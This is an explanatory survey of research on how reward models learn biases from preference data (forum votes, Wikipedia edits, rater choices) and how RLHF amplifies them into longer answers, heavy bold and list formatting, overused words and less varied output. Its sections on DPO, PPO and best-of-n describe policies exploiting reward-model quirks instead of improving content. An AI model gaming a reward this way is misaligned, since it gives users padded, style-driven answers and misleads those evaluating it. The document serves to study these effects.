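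To test cause and effect, the researchers selected pairs from UltraFeedback in which the AI ratings differed clearly, and deleted every example containing the format in question. They then added a small number of pairs in which only the chosen answer had the format, and trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B on the mixture.

| Biased pairs added | How often the list version scored higher | How often the bold version scored higher |
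|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The base collection held 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few were enough because the two answers in an added pair differed almost only in format, which made adjusting the score for format the only general way to lower the loss. The cleaned dataset also contained no examples of a formatted answer losing. Counterexamples in an ordinary dataset would probably weaken the effect, so the experiment shows how quickly a reward model can pick up a format bias without them.

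When none of the training pairs were biased, the reward model scored the bold version higher in 57.5% of the 200 test pairs. For a sample of that size, this is only marginally different from an even split, but it is consistent with a slight preference that came from somewhere other than the training pairs.

### What optimisation does with the bias

Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model with both implanted biases to select the best of n answers from the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, which already used a lot of formatting. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold type went from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists went from 57.1% to 64.4%.

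These increases are far smaller than in the toy case, where best-of-n always picks the favoured style. Real answers to one prompt differ in many ways that affect the score, so format often doesn't determine which one scores highest. Some prompts may also rarely produce an answer with bold text or a list, even in 256 attempts.

Training had a larger effect. The starting model, a version of Llama-3-8B, used bold type in only 0.37% of its answers and lists in 27%. The researchers used three methods to train a separate policy from it. In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the answers and the reward model labels them before training begins. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new answers at each of three stages and the reward model labels those. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also has the policy write new answers as it trains.

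| Policy | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Offline and iterative DPO used the same number of prompts and reward-model labels, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference between them. Each stage of iterative training begins from a policy that already produces more bold text, which gives the reward model more bold answers to score highly. Zhang's team say format is easier to exploit than content because a policy can put bold headings on almost any answer, whereas improving the content takes more knowledge or reasoning.

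Iterative training also improved the policy by other measures, so some of the extra formatting may reflect more effective training. On AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, the iterative policy's length-adjusted win rate was 33.1%, compared with 21.4% for the offline policy. Heavy formatting also appeared without the implanted bias. Another team had trained a policy from the same starting model, using iterative DPO and a reward model that nobody had deliberately biased, and that policy used bold type in 41.5% of its answers.

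### Preferences from the base model

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so it already has biases before it is trained on preference pairs. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

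Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. An earlier study tested two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love".

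The researchers then trained their own reward models from both base models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference. Even after 100,000 pairs, a similar gap remained between reward models built on Qwen and those built on either of the other two base models. HelpSteer3 has about 40,000 pairs, so a reward model trained on human data of that size could easily keep some of the leanings it started with.

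These are differences in values, measured mostly on one-word answers, and preferences for style may not be as durable. Christian's team consider RLHF effective at changing style and tone. But their comparison of the underlying language models includes a hint about layout. For the "greatest thing ever" question, they calculated which words or symbols best distinguished a small Gemma model from a small Llama one. "Love" ranked second for Gemma, behind the pair of asterisks that marks bold type.

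### Traces of how the data were collected

A reward model can also learn patterns in the dataset that have little to do with what people want. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, which contains answers from 21 language models. The reward models were not given the names of these language models, but which one had written each answer was among the strongest predictors of the reward models' performance. They consistently scored some language models' answers higher, apparently based on their writing habits, and did badly on unseen pairs in which a person had preferred an answer from a less popular model.

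This is a reasonable shortcut within PRISM, because people generally preferred the models that scored higher. It would fail on a weak model that had copied a strong model's style, or on a good model with an unfamiliar style. It could also make a popular model's habits a standard of quality, including habits that had nothing to do with its popularity.

In COMMUNITY, all the answers to a prompt come from the same model, so reward models can't use this shortcut, and the trace came from recruitment instead. The reward models predicted the choices of people with at most a secondary education much less well when they hadn't been trained on data from this group. Nearly everyone in the group had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven's team found no difference in the group's English or in the topics they discussed, and concluded that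 the reward models had memorised something about the group through its prompts and choices. But the group may prefer different answers, in which case the reward models had learned the majority's taste and applied it to everyone.

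## What do forum votes and Wikipedia edits teach a reward model?

Most developers can't afford as many human comparisons as they want, but websites have been collecting judgements of text for decades. Forum users vote on each other's answers, and Wikipedia editors undo bad changes. Researchers have turned these votes and edits into millions of preference pairs. If preference data favour encyclopaedic summaries and polite, popular comments, as is often claimed, the tendency should be easiest to find in these pairs. Whether it appears depends on how researchers build them, because a pair gives no evidence of a preference for any feature its two texts share.

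### How Anthropic built its pairs

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) introduced a training stage called preference model pre-training ("preference model" is another name for a reward model). In this stage, a language model learns to compare texts from millions of pairs taken from public websites. It then learns from a much smaller set of task-specific comparisons, typically thousands or tens of thousands.

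| Source | Training pairs | Which text counts as better |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | The answer with more upvotes, on a compressed scale |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The section after an editor undid suspected vandalism |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more upvotes |

On Stack Exchange, an answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Two answers could be paired only if their scores differed. Unaccepted answers with 2 and 4 upvotes both scored 2, so they could not be paired. Neither could an accepted answer with 10 upvotes and an unaccepted one with 20, which both scored 4. The Reddit pairs share a post and any earlier comments in the thread, and differ only in the last comment. They come from communities that the researchers considered high-quality, such as AskHistorians and explainlikeimfive.

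The extra stage clearly raised the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters when the final training used only 500 pairs. With 5,000 pairs, it helped large models less. The tests covered summaries, common-sense reasoning and ethical judgements, which have little to do with Wikipedia or programming questions, so the models must have learned something general from the extra stage. None of the tests compared an encyclopaedic answer with a conversational one.

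### Clean text against damaged text

Suppose a vandal adds a nonsensical phrase to a sentence about the length of the Danube, and an editor removes it. The damaged and restored sections form a pair. Both are encyclopaedic prose, so their shared style cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss, and the model learns from the comparison to score clean text above damaged text. It can't learn to score an encyclopaedia article above a chatty explanation of the same river, because no pair contains the chatty explanation.

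Some vandalism is informal, such as slang or insults, so a reward model might learn to penalise slang within formal prose, which is much narrower than a general preference for encyclopaedic answers. The model also can't learn to value references from these pairs, because Askell and colleagues removed citations, links and tables from the sections and left out bibliographies.

Before training, they also turned every pair, "A is better than B", into two comparisons. One compares text A after the word GOOD with the same text after the word BAD, and the GOOD version wins. The other does the same with text B, and the BAD version wins. The gap between the model's two scores for a text reflects its estimate of how likely that text is to be the better one of its original pair. Half the Wikipedia sections are labelled GOOD and half BAD, so encyclopaedic style still doesn't indicate the right label.

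Accuracy was about 5 points higher with this form than with ordinary comparisons when the final training used 500 pairs, and 2 points higher with 5,000. The researchers suggest that a model trained on ordinary comparisons learns a detailed ranking of forum answers and has to unlearn part of it when new data follow a different ranking. An experiment with artificial rankings supported this explanation.

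The model could still have learned to favour encyclopaedic style through another part of the training. The researchers added a second loss, with equal weight, for predicting the better text word by word. On Wikipedia pairs, this loss trains the model to produce encyclopaedic prose. That might lead it to score such prose more highly, but the experiments did not test this.

The effect may be weak. Wikipedia supplied only about 17% of the combined pairs, and the model had already trained on 400 billion tokens, mostly from the web and books, so the style was hardly new to it. A model can also learn to predict a style without learning to reward it. If the researchers applied the second loss to the GOOD and BAD comparisons as described, half the texts it trained the model to predict were the worse ones, including vandalised sections, each following the word BAD.

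Askell and colleagues added this loss because only comparison and prediction together gave a consistent gain, not because of Wikipedia's style. Comparison alone helped when the final training set was very small, but with more data it did worse than skipping the stage. Prediction alone did about as well as skipping it. The researchers guess that comparison alone tends to teach "trivial" features, such as the length of a text or how often certain tokens appear, and that predicting the text forces the model to learn more about its language. They didn't test this guess, though it fits the later evidence on shortcuts.

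### What a vote measures besides quality

A forum vote differs from a rater's choice because the voter may never have seen the other answer. Suppose two equally good answers each earn an upvote from 5% of their readers. If one appears within an hour of the question and reaches 1,000 readers, while the other appears the next day and reaches 200, they get 50 and 10 votes. Comparing the vote counts then shows a clear preference for the first answer, even though readers upvoted both at the same rate.

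Earlier votes also influence later ones. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor showed this in a randomised experiment, published in *Science* in 2013, on more than 100,000 comments on a social news site. They gave each new comment an upvote, a downvote or no vote. An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and raised its final score by 25% on average. Users largely corrected the artificial downvotes. Because the votes were assigned at random, the comments' quality can't explain the difference. A comment whose style appeals to its first few readers could similarly end up with a higher score than its appeal to later readers would justify.

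Votes also reflect the taste of a community, so a reward model trained on them learns the preferences of the people who happened to read the posts. Voters on AskHistorians and explainlikeimfive favor different kinds of explanation, and Reddit users in general seem to like informal, definite answers.

Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset from about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. They included a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was not posted before the other, so its lead can't be due to having been visible longer. It may still have benefited from early votes or a better position on the page.

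Under this rule the preferred comment is never the older one, so any trace of having been written later predicts the label. A late commenter may refer to earlier replies, or may have taken longer and written more. A reward model could learn these signs instead of helpfulness, although this too is only an inference. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) used the dataset to train for helpfulness, and its best reward model predicted the preferred comment in 83.2% of pairs. The labels therefore follow a pattern that a model can learn, but this accuracy doesn't show how much of the pattern is helpfulness.

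It is easier to judge how much votes reveal about preference when other people have compared the same items directly. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed data from a game in which players saw two images from Reddit and chose the one they preferred. Reddit's votes predicted a player's choice about as well as a panel of 2.39 other players would, so a poll of three was more informative than the votes, even though most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of them.

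Knowing which image had more votes raised the chance of naming a player's favourite from 50% to about 58%. Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences in taste, but those limit the panels too, so they don't explain why thousands of votes are only as informative as a few players' choices. Possible reasons include the influence of earlier votes, unequal exposure, and differences between Reddit's users and the players. The analysis used only which image was ahead, not the margin, and it didn't cover written answers, on which voters might agree more.

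Wang and colleagues found a related pattern in text when they trained reward models on Stack Exchange pairs with different vote gaps. A model trained on pairs in which one answer led by only 1 or 2 votes did about as well as one trained on pairs with a lead of 11 or more. The two models scored within 2 points of each other on all but two tests, and each did better on one of those. A large lead may therefore reflect the size of the audience more than the difference in quality.

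### What a votes-only model gets wrong

In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft trained a small reward model, with about 220 million parameters, only on Stack Exchange votes. They used 905,000 questions, each with at least one pair of answers in which one had 30% more upvotes than the other. They then trained more models on the same votes plus artificial pairs, with each kind of pair meant to teach one principle.

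The votes-only model had trouble recognising off-topic answers. For each question, the researchers mixed the real answers with about 40 answers to related questions and had the model rank them all. They scored each ranking as 100 divided by the position of the most upvoted real answer, so second place earned 50, and averaged the scores over the questions. The votes-only model scored 31, compared with 15 for ranking the answers by length. People seldom post an answer to the wrong question, so the model had few chances to learn from votes that relevance matters.

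To correct this, Rosset and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer was written for a related question. They chose popular answers more often than unpopular ones, so that both answers in a pair would have the length, links and style of a well-liked answer. Telling them apart then depends on whether the answer fits the question. With these pairs added, the score rose to 64.

The model also gave ChatGPT's answers low scores, even though human judges preferred them to the most upvoted human answer 57% of the time. To measure how far the model's scores departed from people's preferences, the researchers collected human judgements on answers to 500 difficult research questions. The answers came from several language models, some of which could search the web, and at least three people judged each pair.

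| Training pairs | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Votes only | 38.3% |
| Votes and off-topic answers | 34.2% |
| Also ChatGPT answers written with and without search results | 56.5% |
| All five kinds of artificial pair | 66.8% |

When people compared GPT-4 with ChatGPT, they chose GPT-4 94% of the time, but the votes-only model agreed with them only 28% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model tended to prefer the answer that people rejected. Rosset and colleagues attribute its low scores for ChatGPT to the style of machine-written answers, noise in the votes and the shortage of irrelevant answers. But adding irrelevant answers slightly worsened agreement on research questions, which suggests that the shortage didn't cause the disagreement there. Agreement improved only with pairs in which ChatGPT had written both answers. Perhaps the model had learned what a good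 forum post looks like and couldn't apply this to other kinds of text.

A model this small may also have relied more on surface features than a larger one would. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs, and it agreed with Arena voters 62.8% of the time on answers that were also machine-written. The tests differ, so size may not fully explain the difference. A larger public reward model trained on Stack Exchange did no better than the votes-only model at ranking answers among off-topic ones.

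### Do votes reward politeness?

In the best-known study of politeness at these sites, *A Computational Approach to Politeness* (2013), Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues had people rate the politeness of requests by Wikipedia editors and Stack Exchange users. Polite Wikipedia editors were more likely to be elected to a position of authority, but became less polite once they had it. On Stack Exchange, users with the highest reputation, which they earn largely through votes on their posts, were less polite than those with the lowest.

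These results don't show that voters favour polite answers. People asking strangers for free help have a reason to be courteous that those giving it don't have. Even if polite questions attract more votes, a reward model can't learn this from a preference pair, because both answers respond to the same question. The finding about reputation suggests that people can collect many votes without being especially polite, but it concerns their requests, not their answers.

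There is less evidence about answers. Oprea and Bâra's near-zero correlation comes from conversations with an AI assistant, where paid raters, not forum users, chose the better reply. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of length and formatting on forum votes, but list emotional preferences among the influences they did not control for. Reddit users also seem to like informality, but an answer's formality doesn't determine whether it is courteous. The claim that highly voted comments teach reward models to favor politeness therefore has little direct support, though this evidence doesn't rule it out.

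### Which forum teaches the most

For their main project, Wang and colleagues first compared three forums. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each, treating the answer with more net upvotes (upvotes minus downvotes) as the chosen one. On Stack Exchange, an answer got one extra vote if the asker had accepted it. Neither they nor Askell and colleagues describe any adjustment for how long an answer had been posted.

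| Training data | Agreement with Arena voters | Correct answer scored above incorrect one | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |

Stack Exchange was the best source on every test. Its moderators remove replies with little substance, which may make its votes more informative about quality. Pairs about mathematics worked almost as well as pairs from the whole site, even on general conversation. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences carry over across topics. This may be because voters on every topic value clarity and correctness, but a shared preference for longer or better formatted answers would carry over just as easily.

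Wang and colleagues also tried removing pairs in which an existing reward model disagreed with the voters. This raised the Quora model's RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4% but the Stack Exchange model's only to 84.9%. A model trained only on the discarded Stack Exchange pairs was wrong on RewardBench about 80% of the time or more. This could happen even if the voters were right, because the discarded pairs are the ones whose labels contradict the existing reward model, and a model trained on them learns the opposite of that model's preferences. The researchers therefore kept the disputed votes in their main dataset.

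### Fifteen million pairs

The main experiment trained language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, with one pass through the data. With more data, models of all sizes got better at rejecting answers that contained planted errors or missed the point of the question. On mathematics, coding and knowledge, where there is a correct answer, only the largest model improved consistently. More data did not help on tests of people's or AI judges' overall preferences, and Wang and colleagues considered style as a possible explanation.

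On Stack Exchange, longer answers get slightly more votes on average, and a reward model learned this very early in training. At that point, it correctly predicted 82% of the held-out pairs in which voters had chosen the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they had chosen the shorter one. A model that used only length would have scored 100% and 0%, so this model was also using other information, but length strongly influenced its predictions.

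As training continued, accuracy on the first group barely changed, while accuracy on the second rose by roughly the same amount each time the data doubled. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models tended to memorise exceptions of this kind, but memorisation can't explain the rise here because these pairs were not in the training data. The model must have learned something about why voters sometimes prefer a shorter answer.

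Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly the models' choices correlated with length and Markdown formatting. The correlation was higher for the models than for the voters, which the researchers take as a sign that the models rely on style too much. It fell as models grew and were trained on more data.

That comparison has the same weakness as comparing win rates. If voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time, the correlation between their choices and length is 0.2. A reward model that has learned only this rate will always predict the longer answer, so its correlation is 1. The decline with scale is better evidence because it suggests that larger models trained on more data use features other than length to predict the voters' choices.

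The decline also affected which answers the reward models selected. The researchers had an existing chatbot model write 256 answers to each prompt, then used best-of-n to choose one with each reward model. The chosen answers got shorter on average as the reward model trained on more votes, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter one. Forum votes therefore don't have to push a policy toward longer answers, although a reward model that is small or trained only briefly on them may do so.

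Whether this counts as progress depends on how the answers are judged. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge picks the best answer from a human perspective, the largest model's choices did best after only 0.6 million pairs, and scores closely tracked answer length. On Arena-Hard, which also uses an AI judge but asks for concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million pairs.

### Crowds, trained annotators and style

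A similar difference appeared between groups of human judges. Wang and colleagues tested their models on Arena votes, on labels from GPT-4, and on HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators followed written guidelines. They then recalculated the results with style control. For each pair, they combined the gap in reward scores with the differences in length, lists, headings and bold type, weighting them to best predict the judges' choices. This adjustment compensates when a judge likes long answers more than the reward model does.

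The adjustment made a large difference to how well the models predicted the preferences of Arena voters and GPT-4, but hardly any for HelpSteer2. It also mattered more for larger models with more training data, which fits the finding that these rely less on style. Trained annotators may be less swayed by style than casual voters, as the earlier evidence on instructions suggests. But the test sets also contain different prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the annotators.

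Style explains only part of why the models stopped improving on these tests. After the adjustment, the largest model mostly did better than the smaller ones, but more training data still brought no clear gain. Wang and colleagues suspect that Stack Exchange voters and these judges also disagree about things that nobody measured.

Some Arena votes are hard to defend by any standard. In one example the researchers chose, a voter preferred a false proof about divisibility to an answer with a correct counterexample, while the forum-trained model scored the correct answer higher. Length and formatting can't explain that vote, because the false proof was shorter and plainer.

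Developers would normally train a forum-trained model further on other preference data, as Anthropic did. Wang and colleagues tested this with three datasets of different sizes. The table shows how often the resulting reward models, without any adjustment for style, rejected well-written answers that were wrong or off topic.

| Further training data | 7 billion parameters: ordinary start → forum start | 72 billion parameters: ordinary start → forum start |
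|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 63.8% → 82.4% | 76.3% → 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 73.0% → 78.2% | 84.5% → 85.9% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 73.5% → 80.5% | 83.2% → 81.9% |

Training on forum votes first helped most when little other data was available. It made the smaller model better at rejecting polished but bad answers in all three cases. For the larger model, the benefit was small with 100,000 further pairs and gone with 800,000.

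## How do these preferences change the way a model writes?

A chatbot's style comes from several stages of training. Pretraining on a huge amount of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers usually fine-tune the base model on example answers and then train it on preferences. The finished version often has "Instruct" in its name. To show that preference training caused a habit, researchers need to compare the same model just before and just after that stage. A difference between a base model and its Instruct version could also come from the example answers, and a difference between a chatbot and human writers could come from any of the three stages.

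Researchers have compared the length and variety of models' answers before and after preference training. For vocabulary and grammar, the best evidence comes from comparing base and Instruct versions of models.

### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, started from versions of Llama-7B that already had fine-tuning on example answers, and trained them further with PPO. They did this in three settings, each with its own preference pairs:

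- WebGPT, with 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions
- Stack, with 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, labelled by upvotes
- RLCD, with 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that a language model wrote to order, one good and one bad, so nobody compared them.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the chosen answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
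| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain due to features other than length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To calculate the last row, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared scores before and after PPO within each group. Any gain within a group must come from something other than length. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers.

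The 98% of the improvement attributed to length may include more than padding, because the method counts everything that usually comes with length, including extra information. On WebGPT and Stack, answer lengths before and after training also hardly overlapped, which left few answers to compare. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the share due to features other than length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. The figure for Stack may be high because its answers were already close to the maximum length.

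WebGPT had the smallest skew toward length, yet its answers more than doubled in length, so the overall skew is a poor predictor of training's effect. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models' predictions stayed close to 50% on most pairs during training. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. Much of what the reward models learned may therefore have come from a small number of easy pairs.

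An experiment on the Stack data gives stronger evidence that the pairs themselves caused the growth in length. The researchers removed pairs until the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter, for length gaps of every size. After PPO with a reward model trained on the remaining pairs, answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO. On RLCD the same treatment only reduced the average from 94 tokens to 82, so balancing the lengths doesn't always remove the tendency toward longer answers.

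### A reward for length alone

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

An answer of exactly the target length scores 1, and the score falls the further the answer is from that length. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table shows how often AI judges, which stood in for human raters, preferred the result to an answer from the starting model.

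| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length formula and no penalty for drifting | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The formula did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of pairs. Training on length must have changed more than the length of the answers, because a preference for long answers among the judges would not explain the results on WebGPT. There, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal's team suggest that the penalty for drifting discourages repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully.

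On WebGPT, the learned reward model led to answers of 230 tokens, almost twice as long as those from the formula, but they scored only 2 points higher with the judges.

These results come from small models and AI judges. In OpenAI's summarisation study, which used human judges, length accounted for less than half of the gain.

### Errors that many reward models share

If the growth in length were a quirk of one reward model, another trained on the same data might not reward it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks. For each size, they started from five language models that differed only in their pretraining seed, and trained each one five times on the task's data.

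On ordinary test pairs, reward models of the same size were about equally accurate. Their scores differed much more on answers produced by optimisation. Given the same 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time. Many errors are therefore specific to individual reward models, and combining the scores of several models reduces the harm.

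All the reward models shared other errors, and tuning the policy amplified them. Summaries became too wordy when the reward came from human comparisons of quality, and assistants tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Since the reward models had different random seeds, these errors most likely came from the preference data or pretraining text they shared.

When Eisenstein and colleagues tuned policies for factual consistency, the summaries instead became too short. A short summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. So whether reinforcement learning lengthens or shortens answers depends on what the reward model has learned to score highly.

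Recent measurements show that long answers are still common but provide less evidence of why. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, a 2026 benchmark, compares reviews of scientific papers by people and by twelve language models. The human reviews average 155 words, while the models' averages range from 194 for Llama 3.3 70B to 516 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The benchmark doesn't test any model as it was before preference training, so it can't separate the effect of raters' preferences from that of example answers or the instructions in the prompt.

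### Words such as "delve"

Soon after chatbots became popular, readers noticed that they overused words such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback was the cause. They had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. The table shows some of the largest differences, in uses per million words.

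| Word | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did. It also used all but one of them more often than the human authors did in the second halves of their abstracts. So pretraining alone doesn't explain the overuse. The exact ratios are unreliable, because 0.6 uses per million in the base model's output is about one use in total. "Radar" is probably an accident of the sample, since several abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model kept writing about it.

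This comparison doesn't separate the effect of preferences from the effect of example answers. Juzek and Ward argue that nobody has shown that fine-tuning on example answers causes overuse, but that doesn't rule it out. They therefore ran a second experiment to test whether people prefer the overused words.

Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. The researchers discarded versions with the most notorious words, such as "realm" and "groundbreaking", which readers might recognise as signs of AI. They scored each remaining version by how many of the Instruct model's favoured words it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had risen more. They then paired high-scoring and low-scoring versions of the same abstract, matched for length, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps.

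The study recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there. Nearly half failed attention checks or answered too fast. The remaining participants gave 4,039 ratings and preferred the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their test assumes that every rating is independent. In fact, each participant rated up to 20 pairs, and each pair received about 135 ratings. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but its reported significance only means that the rate differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and chance could easily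 produce a gap of that size.

Even if the preference is real, it may be too small to explain the overuse. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the wordier version by 2.6, but the use of "nuanced" rose more than eightyfold. Participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. The researchers noticed this difference only afterwards and suggest that the word may have stood out. A reward model could have exaggerated a slight preference, or some of the overuse could come from the example answers.

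Hamilton and Mimno, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), traced one open model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Post-training uses both example answers and preference pairs, so this places the cause after pretraining but doesn't show that raters preferred such stories.

It is also unclear why raters would prefer these words. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat them as a sign of quality. Raters' age may also matter, since they tend to be young and most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Some commentators have proposed that the words are ordinary in the English of countries where many raters live, but an earlier study by Juzek and Ward found no support for this.

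### Dense, noun-heavy grammar

Tuning changes grammar as well as vocabulary. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues took about 500 words from each of thousands of human texts, including fiction, news, academic writing and speech transcripts (*Do LLMs write like humans?*, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025). They asked six models to write the next 500 words in the same style, then compared the results with the human continuations by counting 66 linguistic features. The linguist Douglas Biber had compiled these features to describe differences between types of writing.

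The base versions of Llama 3 used most stylistic features at close to human rates, but the Instruct versions and GPT-4o used several much more often. GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, as in its sentence "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") about twice as often as people. The larger model in each family wrote in much the same style as the smaller one, so greater ability doesn't seem to bring a model's style closer to human writing.

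This dense style is common in academic and reference writing, which gives some support to the claim that tuned models sound encyclopaedic, but their vocabulary is less so. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, with "tapestry" appearing in 23% of its texts. Reinhart and colleagues note that such words are unremarkable in fiction but conspicuous in a newspaper or an academic paper. Llama's Instruct versions also overused "camaraderie", though less than GPT-4o, while the words the base versions overused most were mostly names and words from individual stories.

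The difference between base and Instruct versions is good evidence that these habits arise after pretraining. Reinhart's team say they can't identify the cause more precisely because companies don't document the later training in enough detail. Raters may have preferred dense prose, or the example answers may have included many summaries, which pack information into nouns. To decide between these explanations, researchers could have people compare plain and noun-heavy versions of the same text and measure an open model's grammar before and after preference training.

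*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar shift when people write with a chatbot's help. Essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. Even when the researchers asked models for minimal edits to existing essays, the models reduced pronouns by 31–56%, while human editors changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5% in most cases. The results don't show which stage of training produced this impersonal style.

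### Fewer different answers

A tuned model asked five times for a joke about cars may tell the same one every time. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse because the model's answers collapse onto the mode, the statistical term for the most likely answer. Optimisation can cause it even if raters don't particularly prefer common answers, as in the bicycle example.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a further cause in the preference data. They argue that raters have a "typicality bias", meaning that they favour text to which a base model assigns high probability, even when it is no better than the alternative. They expect this bias because people tend to like what is familiar and what is easy to read.

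To measure it, they used HelpSteer, in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating. They calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under a large base model, then used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how well the difference within each pair predicted which answer people rated more helpful.

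The weight, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. This effect is moderate, since an answer that was more typical than the other by one standard deviation of the differences in typicality had about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating.

The result is clearly not due to chance, but among equally correct answers, the more probable one may also have been clearer, more complete or closer to the question. Length could matter too, since later words in a text are usually easier to predict, so longer answers tend to have a higher average. A stricter test would also match the answers on length and on coherence, which HelpSteer's raters scored separately.

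Zhang, Yu and colleagues also checked four other datasets with five smaller base models. The models assigned the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in about 54–62% of pairs. The answers in these pairs weren't matched on correctness, so the skew isn't necessarily a bias. Only part of this evidence concerns human preferences, because GPT-4 labelled one dataset, UltraFeedback, and another has labels of mixed origin.

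### How a taste for typical text narrows the output

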